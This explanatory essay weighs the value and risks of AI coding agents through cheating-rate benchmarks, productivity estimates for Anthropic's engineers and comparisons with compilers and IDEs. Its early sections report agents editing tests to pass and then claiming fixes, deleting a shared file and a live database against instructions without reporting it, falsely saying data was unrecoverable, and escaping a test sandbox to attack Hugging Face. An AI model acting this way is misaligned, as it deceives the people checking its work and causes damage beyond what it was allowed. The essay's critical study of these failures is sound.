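An agent can also satisfy the checks on a task without doing what the user wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, it might edit a failing test to make it pass, then report that it has fixed the bug. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that searched a project's later history during a benchmark and found the fix a person had written. A new bug has no existing fix to find, so this kind of cheating can also make benchmark scores too high.

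The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tracker rates of 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 14.1 per cent for the older Claude Opus 5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

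In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up disk space in a file store that several teams shared. The agent did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without reporting this.

The small differences near the top of the ranking may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The gap between the best and worst models is much too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its scenarios are designed to detect cheating, and the rate on a company's own tasks could be quite different.

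Cheating costs more than an honest failure because it misleads the person who checks the work. Suppose a programmer relies entirely on the agent's report, and each undetected cheat costs 2,000, like the defect in the earlier example. The expected loss per job is then 16 at a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent, 82 at 4.1 per cent and 1,256 at 62.8 per cent. The tool in that example saved 240 before defects. A programmer who reads the changes would catch many of the cheats, but the reading takes time.

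People cheat on tests too, and many programmers have switched off a failing test to meet a deadline. The tracker gives no cheating rate for people, so it is useful for choosing between models but doesn't show how much cheating an agent adds to a team's work. Such figures may soon be easier to collect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without a person or another model having to judge.

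### A deleted database

Because agents run commands, some of their mistakes do damage immediately. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin published the exchange as it happened. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

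The permanent damage was small because a copy existed, but Lemkin might have lost the data if he had believed the agent. Separating the databases, like running Steam from its own user account, is a precaution that works even if the agent doesn't follow its instructions.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. A language model labelled 622 of them as destructive actions. It also rated 121 of the 3,607 as severe, meaning that the harm was irreversible or critical. Nobody verified the reports or counted the jobs in which nothing went wrong, so they show that such accidents happen but not how often.

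Tufano and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that internal Amazon documents linked a series of serious outages partly to changes made with AI. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had not been using the agents.

A clean record is weak evidence that rare losses won't occur. If a team has run 1,000 agent jobs without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. If a disaster costs 200,000, the expected loss could be as much as 600 per job, well above the saving of 240. The team would need about 2,500 clean jobs to rule out an expected loss larger than the saving. Restricting the agent's access to live data is a much quicker way to reduce the risk.

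### Models that find and repair flaws

The same abilities help people to remove errors. In a 2026 talk described in *Vibe Coding*, Daniel Stenberg, who created the data-transfer program curl, said that skilled people were using AI to find deep vulnerabilities that no earlier tool had found. He had also ended curl's rewards programme for bug reports after six years, because worthless AI-written reports were taking up too much of the maintainers' time. *Vibe Coding* also reports that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to about fifty organisations because it judged the model better than most people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

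A team can write a program by hand and still ask a model to look for flaws in it. If that is the baseline, AI code generation should get no credit for finding flaws that a model would have found either way. Better tools for finding flaws also help attackers, which makes any flaw that remains more dangerous.

Tests and compilers catch many mistakes with little effort. A call to a function that doesn't exist stops most programs from compiling, and an agent that runs the compiler can often correct the call before anyone sees it. The ChatGPT users in Tufano and colleagues' study often had to run the code themselves and report the error to ChatGPT. All 20 interviewees used some combination of reading, testing and automatic checks, and many asked a second model to review the first model's work.

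Tests written by the model that wrote the code give less protection, because the code and the tests may reflect the same misunderstanding of the task. Several interviewees found that AI-written tests missed important cases, and in some of the conversations the tests expected the wrong answer. Nineteen of the 20 interviewees also mentioned subtle bugs that were hard to find by reading the code. A test written by someone who knows what the program should do is more likely to catch these bugs.

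### Using defect figures in the formula

The closest published figure for Δp, the added chance of a defect in the net value formula, is the odds ratio of 1.62 from *Who Finishes the Job?*. Converting that ratio to Δp requires the team's own starting rate. If 5 per cent of the team's hand-written changes need a later fix, the ratio implies 7.9 per cent with an agent. At 2,000 per defect, the difference costs 57 per job, which leaves 183 of the 240 in the earlier example. If 20 per cent of hand-written changes need a fix, the ratio implies 28.8 per cent with an agent, which leaves 63.

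An odds ratio of 1.62 can raise the rate by at most about 12 percentage points, whatever the starting rate, and 12 points is the break-even point in that example. Most follow-up fixes probably cost much less than 2,000, especially when the agent writes them. The result would still be an estimate for open-source pull requests, and a company that records its own fixes can make a better one.

The share of pull requests that maintainers reject belongs in T1, not Δp. Higher complexity reduces ΔV, but the Cursor study doesn't estimate by how much. A team could estimate the reduction by recording how long people take to make similar changes to AI-written and hand-written parts of the same program.

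The security benchmarks do not show how much AI raises the chance of a flaw in ordinary work, because they use unusually risky tasks and have no human score for comparison. Cheating rates have the same two problems. The 87 types of mistake and the 3,607 incident reports cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because there is no total to divide them by. They can still help reduce errors, for example by prompting a reviewer to check an unfamiliar hash or an administrator to keep an agent away from the live database.

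## How much value Anthropic's extra code represents

Code can be free of defects and still be worth very little, so counting errors doesn't show how much a company gains from its agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged 8 times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Anthropic's Claude models started to run code instead of only suggesting it. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged.

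Anthropic called the 8-fold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The company doesn't reward employees for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad the code. In March 2026 it asked 130 people in its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, compared with having no AI. It told them to consider only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

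### Three ways to measure the gain

People who say that AI has made them four times as productive may be comparing quite different things. METR distinguishes three measures:

- Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster a person can do the work they would have done on a typical day without AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is how many times faster they can do the work they choose now that they have AI.
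- Uplift in value is how many times more valuable their output is with AI, allowing for the change in what they work on.

Under some simplifying assumptions, these always come in the same order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests. AI doubles the speed of writing pull requests but not documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each.

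| | Hours each, without AI | Number done without AI | Hours each, with AI | Number done with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Pull requests | 1 | 4 | ½ | 8 |

The old day's work took 8 hours and would take 6 with AI, an uplift of 33 per cent on old tasks. The new day's work takes 8 hours and would have taken 12 without AI, an uplift of 50 per cent on new tasks. The uplift in value is between the two and depends on how well extra pull requests make up for the documents the engineer didn't write. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, as METR assumes for illustration, it rises 41 per cent, from 4 to 5.66.

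The old tasks give a lower limit because the engineer could have used the saved time to do a third more of everything. The engineer chose a different mix instead, which was presumably at least as valuable. The new tasks give an upper limit because, without AI, the engineer could have spent those 12 hours on a better mix.

The gap between the limits widens as the tool gets faster. In a second example, a pull request takes 5 hours without AI and 1 hour with it, while a document still takes 1 hour. The uplift is 67 per cent on old tasks, 124 per cent in value and 200 per cent on new tasks. All three figures describe the same engineer, so a vendor and a sceptic could accurately quote different ones.

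Economists worked out this ordering for the cost of living in the 1920s. The benefit of a price cut looks larger when it is calculated on the goods people buy after the cut instead of those they bought before. Fogel's social saving has the same bias as uplift on new tasks.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves the ordering for people who divide their time optimally and whose output doubles in value if they do twice as much of everything. Real people may not divide their time optimally, because they choose tasks by how much they think AI helps, and METR's first trial found that developers can be badly wrong about that. They may also spend time on AI now to be faster later. METR accepts that such behaviour could reverse the order.

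### Cadillac tasks

The gap between speed and value is widest for tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". The name comes from *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham 2026), which compares language models to a drop in the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota, with other car prices unchanged. Someone who would never have paid the old price may now buy the Cadillac and benefit from it, but by less than the full difference in price.

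Either Cunningham or Whitfill began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. An app that would once have taken him months took minutes. Earlier tools had also made this quicker, but not enough to make it worth the trouble. Both regard the gain in value as modest, because he had written almost no such software before, so an app can't have been worth months of work to him.

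A few jobs of this kind can dominate a measure of speed. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 4 hours of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. In a 40-hour week, the other 36 hours are unchanged and the 4 hours count as 120, for a total of 156. The academic appears to be 3.9 times as fast, although the only extra output is the website.

If someone does a job in an hour with AI but wouldn't have spent 30 hours doing it by hand, the job is probably worth between 1 and 30 hours of their other work. A report from Anthropic shows how wide that range can be. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic had not assigned anyone to do it, so the fixes were probably worth less than four years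 of an engineer's time, but customers who ran into those errors may still have benefited a lot.

### What technical workers report

METR's 2026 survey had 349 respondents, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also tried to measure value separately with three questions, such as how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

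If an engineer costs $15,000 a month and produced work worth that much without AI, even the lowest of these gains, 1.4 times, would be worth $6,000 a month to the employer. That is seven times what the company with the doubling target was spending on Claude Code per developer in April 2026.

METR had several reasons to doubt the answers. Two questions about value should have given nearly the same result but did not. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had judged their speed in the first trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to do so.

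Respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in METR's first trial felt faster with AI but were slower. The survey covered different people doing different work, so some respondents may have been right.

The median respondent said they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This seems consistent with a large gain, but METR considers it weak evidence. Nobody had to pay, and some people named sums larger than their estimated salary. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the salaries from each person's employer and location. An employee's answer also leaves out most of what the employer gains, and may include what the employee would pay for easier or more enjoyable work.

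### Seven people's sessions with Claude Code

Amy Deng's transcript study for METR relied less on people's impressions. It covered seven METR technical staff who used Claude Code in January 2026. To estimate each person's time, Deng counted the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message, counting each period once however many agents were running. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results by hand.

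The estimated time without AI was about 1.5 to 13 times the time people actually spent, depending on the person. Deng treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain. They cover only jobs that people chose to give to Claude Code, so they measure uplift on new tasks, and on the part of those tasks where AI probably helped most. Someone who works 4 times as fast during 4 hours of coding, and gains nothing during 4 hours of meetings, does 20 hours' worth of work in 8, or 2.5 times as much, before any allowance for Cadillac tasks.

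Cadillac tasks were common for at least one person. Deng had a colleague examine eight of their own pull requests, and the equivalent of three and a half were work the colleague would not have done without AI. Those made up about 47 per cent of the estimated time all eight would have taken by hand.

Deng compared the model's time estimates with 34 made by people. The model was typically within a factor of two or three of them, but it usually gave the longer time. When several staff members estimated their own savings for a few days, every estimate was below the calculated figure. The bound is not firm, because these checks were small and because someone could gain more from AI in work that the records didn't cover.

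The person with the highest figure ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. This might be a real advantage that METR's trials missed, since developers in the first trial did one task at a time. But a person with several agents to keep busy may give them less important jobs.

### Kwa's estimate from the amount of code

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, approached the question from the other direction, by asking what 8 times as much code implies about a researcher's total output. His simplest model treats research as a combination of two inputs, code and everything else, such as planning experiments and discussing results:

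Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. Kwa assumed that AI gives no help with the other work, so N stays the same. If the amount of code then grows by a factor of M, the uplift in the researcher's output is

U = M^β

With M = 8 and half the time spent on coding, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83. So 8 times as much code is worth about as much as having every researcher work 2.83 times as fast at everything.

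The simple model assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, between code and other work is 1. The elasticity is zero for left and right shoes, since a second left shoe is useless on its own, and very high for butter and margarine. Kwa used a more general model to test other values:

U = (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Here g is the factor by which AI speeds up each hour of coding. For a given σ and M = 8, the two equations determine g and U. They also imply how much of the day researchers now spend coding.

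| Elasticity σ | Speed of coding, g | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's output, U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The result hardly changes across the three rows, although they describe very different working days. With an elasticity of 0.5, researchers spend most of their time on other work. They can produce 8 times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast, and the time this frees makes up for the limited use of extra code. With an elasticity of 2, they code nearly all day, so each hour of coding need only be 4.8 times as productive. These effects almost cancel when M is close to e², or about 7.4, which Kwa calls a coincidence.

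The estimate is much more sensitive to β. Kwa chose 50 per cent because it was roughly the median of what people he asked thought reasonable, and acknowledged that it was very uncertain. If researchers used to spend 30 per cent of their time coding, 8 times as much code multiplies their output by only 1.87. If they used to spend 70 per cent, it multiplies their output by 4.29. Output more than doubles only if coding used to take more than a third of their time.

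### Reasons the true gain could be smaller

AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, so Kwa also built a version that treats the two separately. For example, if low-stakes code used to take up half of the coding time, AI might make it 22.6 times as fast to write and high-stakes code only 2.8 times as fast. The researcher's output would then rise by a factor of 2.49. As that share varies over the range Kwa finds plausible, the factor stays between 2.33 and 2.66.

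Models may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers added about 1.83 times as many lines per pull request on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. The sample was small and the models were old, and Kwa calls the estimate sketchy. But if the same ratio applied at Anthropic, the real increase in code would be about 4.4 times, and the two-kind model would give an output of 1.84 to 2.08 times.

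Kwa doubts that this effect exceeds a factor of two. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when models already wrote most of the code, then 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. As far as he could tell, the newer models were not much wordier than the older ones, so most of that growth must have another cause. But he admits that people who produce code very fast may stop reading it, and it can then become bloated without their noticing.

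Cadillac tasks are another possible reason. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR build a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, or redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. The model accounts for some of this by assuming that each extra line is worth less than the one before. But it also assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research, so it doesn't account for people who write code because it is fun or because their employer encourages it.

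Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, and that 2.5 times is a reasonable central estimate. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's developer trials, finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on one measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and about half of it has very little value, the amount of useful code has grown roughly 2.5-fold. The simple model then gives only a 1.6-fold increase in output.

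Rush's objection also affects a second result of Kwa's. Kwa argues that an 8-fold increase in code rules out an elasticity much below 0.5, because people would have to code implausibly fast. This seems to conflict with Demirer and colleagues, who used GitHub data to estimate an elasticity of 0.25 for code and human effort. At that elasticity, people would have to code about 270 times as fast if there were 8 times as much code, but only about 6 times as fast if there were 2.5 times as much useful code, which is easy to believe. The two elasticities measure somewhat different things, but lower-value code would explain much of the gap.

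The gain could also be larger than Kwa's estimate. If AI makes the other half of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, the simple model's result rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Anthropic's staff do use Claude for more than coding. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that as agents spread through the company, each sales representative closed more sales and staff processed more contracts. They also found that individual employees' output rose as they took up new tools. Sales are a more direct measure of value than lines of code, though a company whose product is in demand might sell more per person anyway.

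The pace of AI progress depends on computing power as well as researchers' output. Kwa uses a rule that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested, in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. Under this rule, making researchers 2.83 times as productive speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.77. This may explain why Anthropic stated in April 2026 that AI had come "well short" of doubling its overall pace, though that was a month before most of its 8-fold figure was complete.

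### From 8 times to 45 times

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, contains a far higher figure. According to Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the average Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the three months to 30 September as in 2024, and Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September.

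Kwa made his estimate around the end of the second quarter and did not apply it to this figure. The results below, which are not Kwa's, come from putting M = 45 into his equations with β still at 0.5.

| Elasticity σ | Speed of coding, g | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's output, U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 550 times | 4% | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 45 times | 50% | 6.7 times |
| 2 | 23 times | 96% | 12.2 times |

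The simple model gives 6.7, but the answer now ranges from about 3.7 to 12.2 depending on the elasticity, because M is far from 7.4 and the two effects no longer cancel. The amount of code alone is not enough to determine which row is right.

Data on how engineers spend their time would narrow the range. The top row holds only if they spend 4 per cent of their time coding, or about 20 minutes of an eight-hour day, and the bottom row only if they spend almost all of it coding. If the true share were between 17 and 83 per cent, as in the table for 8 times as much code, output would be between 4.8 and 9.4 times its old level. Anthropic could narrow the range further by asking its engineers how they spend the day, although it would have to decide whether directing an agent counts as coding.

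The two figures for code may not be comparable. Kwa took 2021 to 2024 as the baseline for the 8-fold increase, while the prospectus uses 2024 alone. This probably matters little, since output per engineer was constant over those years, but the difference in units matters more. The earlier figure is the number of merged lines divided by the number of people who had contributed code in the past twelve months. The prospectus refers to engineers, and Montoro notes that it does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes.

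The speed of the change is another reason for caution. Code per person rose by about 40 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2026. A rise from 8 to 45 times in the next quarter would be more than fivefold. Agents may have taken over that much more of the work during the summer. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August, agents that employees were interacting with worked six hours for each hour an employee worked. The later figure may also include kinds of code that the earlier one left out.

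In either case, people can't be reading most of it. An engineer who spent an hour a day on colleagues' code in 2024 would need 45 hours a day to read the same share at the same speed. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and they call human attention the bottleneck. Anthropic had already found that human review was holding back its code, and now has Claude check each proposed change before an engineer can merge it. Anthropic's test on old changes found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai failures. That makes the code safer, but checking for bugs doesn't show whether anyone needed the change.

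Most of the extra code could be padding and the gain could still be large. In the simple model, output doubles when the amount of useful code rises fourfold. With 45 times as much code, that would happen if only one line in eleven were as valuable as a line from 2024. Rush's two discounts, which together divide the amount of code by three, would leave 15 times as much useful code and 3.9 times the output. However, discounts that seemed reasonable for 8 times as much code may be too small for 45 times as much.

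Under Greenblatt's rule, researchers who are 3.7 to 12.2 times as productive would make overall progress two to four times as fast. Anthropic has claimed less than this. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that in early November the company considered itself close to a threshold of drastically faster progress, so it had presumably not reached it. ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026) reports that Claude was doing 26 per cent of the work of developing new models by itself, up from nothing seven months earlier, in February. Both this figure and the 90 per cent of code are shares of work, so Fogel's warning about the railroads' share of traffic applies to them.

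None of these estimates subtracts the cost of running the agents. Anthropic doesn't pay a retail price for Claude, but its agents use computing power that could otherwise serve customers or run experiments. If agents multiply an engineer's output by 2.5, an engineer who produced $15,000 worth of work a month would produce $22,500 more. That would be a net gain as long as the agents cost less than $22,500 a month per engineer, but Anthropic would have to publish its costs for outsiders to check whether they do.

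## What AI code generation shares with the earlier tools and where it differs

Anthropic's engineers can no longer read most of the code that their agents write. Programmers rarely read compiler output either, and few worry about it. The comparison is reassuring only if models share the features that make compiler output safe to leave unread. The table compares AI code generation with compilers, shells and IDEs.

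| | Compiler | Shell | IDE | AI code generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it is for | Turning source code into machine instructions | Running and combining existing programs | Finding, completing and restructuring code | Writing code from a request in ordinary language |
| How its errors show | A crash or, rarely, instructions that do the wrong thing | An error message, an empty result or missing files | Usually code that no longer compiles | Anything from an invented function name to working code that does the wrong job |
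| Who checks the output | Mostly the compiler's developers and its other users | The person who typed the command, often after it has run | The compiler and the programmer's tests | The programmer, reviewers, tests and often a second model |
| What text people keep | The source code | The script, if anyone saves it | The source code, with the IDE's changes | The generated code, and seldom the request |
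| What it costs to run | Usually only computer time | Usually only computer time | Nothing extra, or a subscription | A subscription or a charge per token |

### The dispute over the analogy

AI code generation resembles compilers, shells and IDEs in that all four take over work that people once did by hand. Haldar, a programmer who uses language models at work and for his own projects, writes that "the entire history of programming is about automating and abstracting away lower-level tasks". In his account, programmers moved from binary code to assembly language, then to compilers and higher-level languages, with each step hiding some detail. He calls models "just the next step in this evolution". He also thinks the resistance to them is familiar, and cites *Does Visual Studio Rot the Mind?*, a 2005 article in which Charles Petzold complained that automatic completion was sapping programmers'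 intelligence.

The IDE is a rather weak precedent for a large gain, though. The randomised trial of code completion described earlier found only a marginal effect, so even if Petzold was wrong about the harm, his opponents were not necessarily right about the benefit.

Castor, in *LLMs Set the Floor—Not the Ceiling—in Developer Tooling*, also says that models can be a next step, as compilers, libraries and automated testing were. But he expects specialised tools to stay ahead wherever they can be more precise. If a program that looks for common mistakes finds 95 per cent of them and a model finds 70 per cent, the program is still worth having. Castor argues that the model is the new baseline, and that anyone who builds a specialised tool now has to show that it beats the model by enough to cover its cost.

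James Bennett's essay *Let's talk about LLMs* is sceptical of large gains but accepts much of the analogy with earlier tools. It quotes the computer scientist David Parnas, who said that automatic programming "always has been a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language". Bennett argues that programmers got most of the gain from higher-level languages long ago, so one more step of the same kind can't help much.

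In the summer of 2026, developers of GHC, the main Haskell compiler, argued on their mailing list over a policy on AI contributions. One pointed out that nobody needs the project's agreement to write code in the text editors Vim or Emacs, and suggested that using models was likewise a contributor's own business. Jaro (2026) rejected the analogy, replying that models are "clearly not just tools". Jaro argued that everyone would treat it as a very serious issue if Vim put subtle bugs into people's code, but when a model does so, "nobody bats an eye". Jaro would have had the same objection to contributors paying unvetted strangers to write their code. Tom (2026) quoted a related view on the list, that a tool for producing huge amounts of "sniff-test passing slop" isn't like other tools.

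"Nobody bats an eye" is an exaggeration, as the argument on the list shows. But Jaro is right about who has to deal with the bug. If Vim introduced a bug, the fault would be in Vim, and its developers could fix it for all users. If a model introduces a bug, the contributor has to find it, or the reviewer does if the contributor misses it. Open-source projects accept code from strangers, so Jaro's comparison supports careful review more than it supports a ban. But bad contributions used to take strangers time to write, which limited their number.

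The day before, Jaro had doubted that generating code could add much to the other uses of models, once a contributor had to review and understand every line. Nobody on the list objected to those other uses, which were prototypes, high-level design, questions and code review. The trials described earlier do not test Jaro's doubt, because they did not compare developers who generate code with developers who use a model for everything else. METR's two trials compared AI with no AI. Microsoft's rollout came closer, because its engineers already had an older assistant, but that assistant also wrote code.

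### Which part of the work each tool removes

Bennett's argument comes from Brooks (1986). *No Silver Bullet* divides the difficulties of programming into two kinds. Essential difficulties belong to the problem, such as working out what a payroll program should do about an employee who changes jobs mid-month. Accidental difficulties come from the means of expression, such as having to choose a memory location for each number. Brooks believed that the hard part was specifying, designing and testing the concepts, and that syntax errors were "fuzz" by comparison.

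If accidental difficulties take up a share *a* of all effort, a tool that removes every one of them multiplies output by

1 / (1 − a)

A tenfold gain therefore requires *a* to be at least nine tenths. Brooks doubted that *a* was still that high, and predicted that no single development in the following decade would bring a tenfold improvement.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much work the older tools removed. Brooks credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. If all of that gain came from removing accidental difficulties, those difficulties had taken up at least 80 per cent of the work. FORTRAN's fourfold saving would put them at 75 per cent of programming and debugging. Brooks also counted Unix and Interlisp, a Lisp environment, among the past successes, because they made it easy to use programs together. People thought these systems had improved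 productivity by whole-number factors. Even a factor of two, the smallest possible, would mean removing half of the remaining work. He expected less from language-specific editors, the ancestors of today's IDEs, which he thought could at most prevent syntax errors and simple semantic errors.

Bennett suspects that in many mature fields the remaining accidental difficulties take up so little time that removing them all would not even double productivity. In an earlier book, Brooks suggested allotting only a sixth of a project's time to coding. On that schedule, a tool that wrote all the code instantly would raise output by 20%. Bennett, who builds web applications with databases, notes that the web framework Rails could generate the skeleton of such a program twenty years ago.

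The arithmetic is sound, but it applies only to tools that leave the essential work untouched, and models help with some of that work. Brooks listed rapid prototyping as a way to tackle it, because he thought clients could not specify a modern program exactly before trying some versions of it. If a rough version takes two weeks to write, a client can see three in six weeks. If it takes two days, the client could see fifteen, given the time and patience to try them. The client still has to decide what the program should do, but has much more information to base the decision on.

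Recent evidence also makes it hard to believe that models only save typing. Anthropic estimated that Claude was doing 26 per cent of the work of developing new models, which includes much besides writing code. The calculation from Anthropic's 45-fold increase in code put researchers' output at between 3.7 and 12.2 times its old level. Brooks's tenfold limit lies inside that range, so those figures neither confirm nor refute it.

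Bennett, writing in April 2026, also relied on reports from companies that sell or study development tools. According to one from CircleCI, which runs automatic checks on new code, only 70.8 per cent of attempts to merge changes into a project's main version succeeded, the lowest share in over five years. CircleCI recommends 90 per cent. For a team that merges five changes a day, the difference is about one extra failure every working day, or 250 hours a year if each takes an hour to repair. These figures combine human-written and AI-generated code, so they cannot measure how much of the decline is due to AI.

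### Repeatability and specification

Many programmers put the difference another way, pointing out that models are not deterministic and can give different outputs for the same input. A post in *Anti-LLM Sentiment Considered Harmful* (2026), a discussion among Haskell users, describes an old division of labour between consistent, largely defect-free tools and creative, error-prone people, and says that models "awkwardly straddle that division".

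A model can produce different code from the same prompt, because it calculates how likely each possible next token is and the software that runs it usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. But variation alone does little harm. The first FORTRAN compiler relied partly on random numbers when it assigned the machine's fast registers. Different numbers might have led it to produce different instructions, but the program would have computed the same answers, perhaps a little more slowly.

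Repeatability isn't enough to make a tool trustworthy. A model with all its randomness switched off would write the same program each time it got the same request, but that program could still be wrong. If a shop owner asked for a program that removes old customers from a mailing list, the model might write one that deletes everyone who has bought nothing for a year, when the owner meant customers who had closed their accounts.

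Compilers have a specification, a statement of correct behaviour against which their output can be judged wrong, and models usually lack one. The source code and the rules of the language together determine what a compiled program must do, except in cases the rules leave open. Yang and colleagues could therefore find hundreds of bugs by testing compilers on random programs. In *Why compiler people say no to AI-generated code*, lechynte notes that a compiler may improve a program only in ways that keep it behaving as the source code requires, while a model can produce code that may or may not be correct. Refactoring commands also have a specification, since they must leave the program's behaviour unchanged. Castor notes that Extract Method can guarantee this under certain assumptions.

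A request in ordinary language specifies much less. "Add a discount for returning customers" leaves open what counts as returning, whether the discount applies to sale items, and what happens when someone sends the goods back. Five such questions with two reasonable answers each allow 32 programs. A model that picks the shop's preferred answer to each question 90 per cent of the time gets all five right only 59 per cent of the time. Dijkstra, a computer scientist whom Bennett quotes, mocked programming in natural language because it makes it so easy to produce "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

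A human programmer given the same one-line request would face the same 32 possibilities. In this respect a model is more like a colleague than a compiler, and teams can use the remedies they already use with colleagues, such as asking questions, writing examples and reviewing the result. Mathematical proof would not remove the difficulty. Brooks pointed out that even perfect verification shows only that a program meets its specification, and that much of the work of building a program is debugging the specification.

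### The text that people keep

Repeatability matters more when someone has to change the program. The programmer in the 1957 case history corrected one of his 47 FORTRAN statements and recompiled. He could throw away the thousand instructions from his first attempt because the compiler could produce a new set from the 47 statements alone.

With AI code generation, people normally keep the generated code and not the request. Running the same request again may produce a program with unrequested differences, and a newer model may produce different code from it even with all randomness off. The next programmer or agent therefore has to read and change the generated code. A compiler permanently reduces the amount of text that people maintain, while a model reduces the work of writing it but can increase the amount. That is why the added complexity in the Cursor study matters. People don't score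 the complexity of compiled instructions because they don't maintain them.

A team could work as FORTRAN programmers did, by keeping a detailed written description and regenerating the code after each change. The description would have to settle every question that matters, and the tests would have to catch every unwanted difference in the new code. A description that complete begins to resemble a program. Parnas similarly argued that automatic programming usually requires people to specify the method of solution, not just the problem. Brooks allowed exceptions, such as programs that generate sorting routines, where a few parameters describe the problem and experts know which method suits each case.

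The text that is kept also affects who can use the tool safely. FORTRAN let engineers write their own programs, and they could check a formula because it looked like the algebra on paper. Someone who has never programmed can ask a model for a program but cannot read the code. Bennett fears that such a program will seem to work and its faults will appear much later, for example as a leak of confidential records or a subtly incorrect financial model. The same person can still check a good deal by running the program on cases where they know the right result.

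### Rebuilding video games from their machine code

Decompilation is one of several programming jobs whose results can be checked almost perfectly, and it shows what a model can do with such a check. It is the reverse of compiling: it tries to recover readable source code from a finished program's machine instructions. Fans decompile old video games so that they can run them on new machines, modify them or study their glitches.

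Matching decompilation means writing source code that compiles to the same bytes as the original game. A volunteer takes one function, studies its machine instructions, writes C code that should do the same, and compiles it with the compiler and settings the game's makers used. A program then compares the result with the original. If even one instruction uses a different register, the match fails and the volunteer tries again. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) describes small teams that spent hours getting a single function to match.

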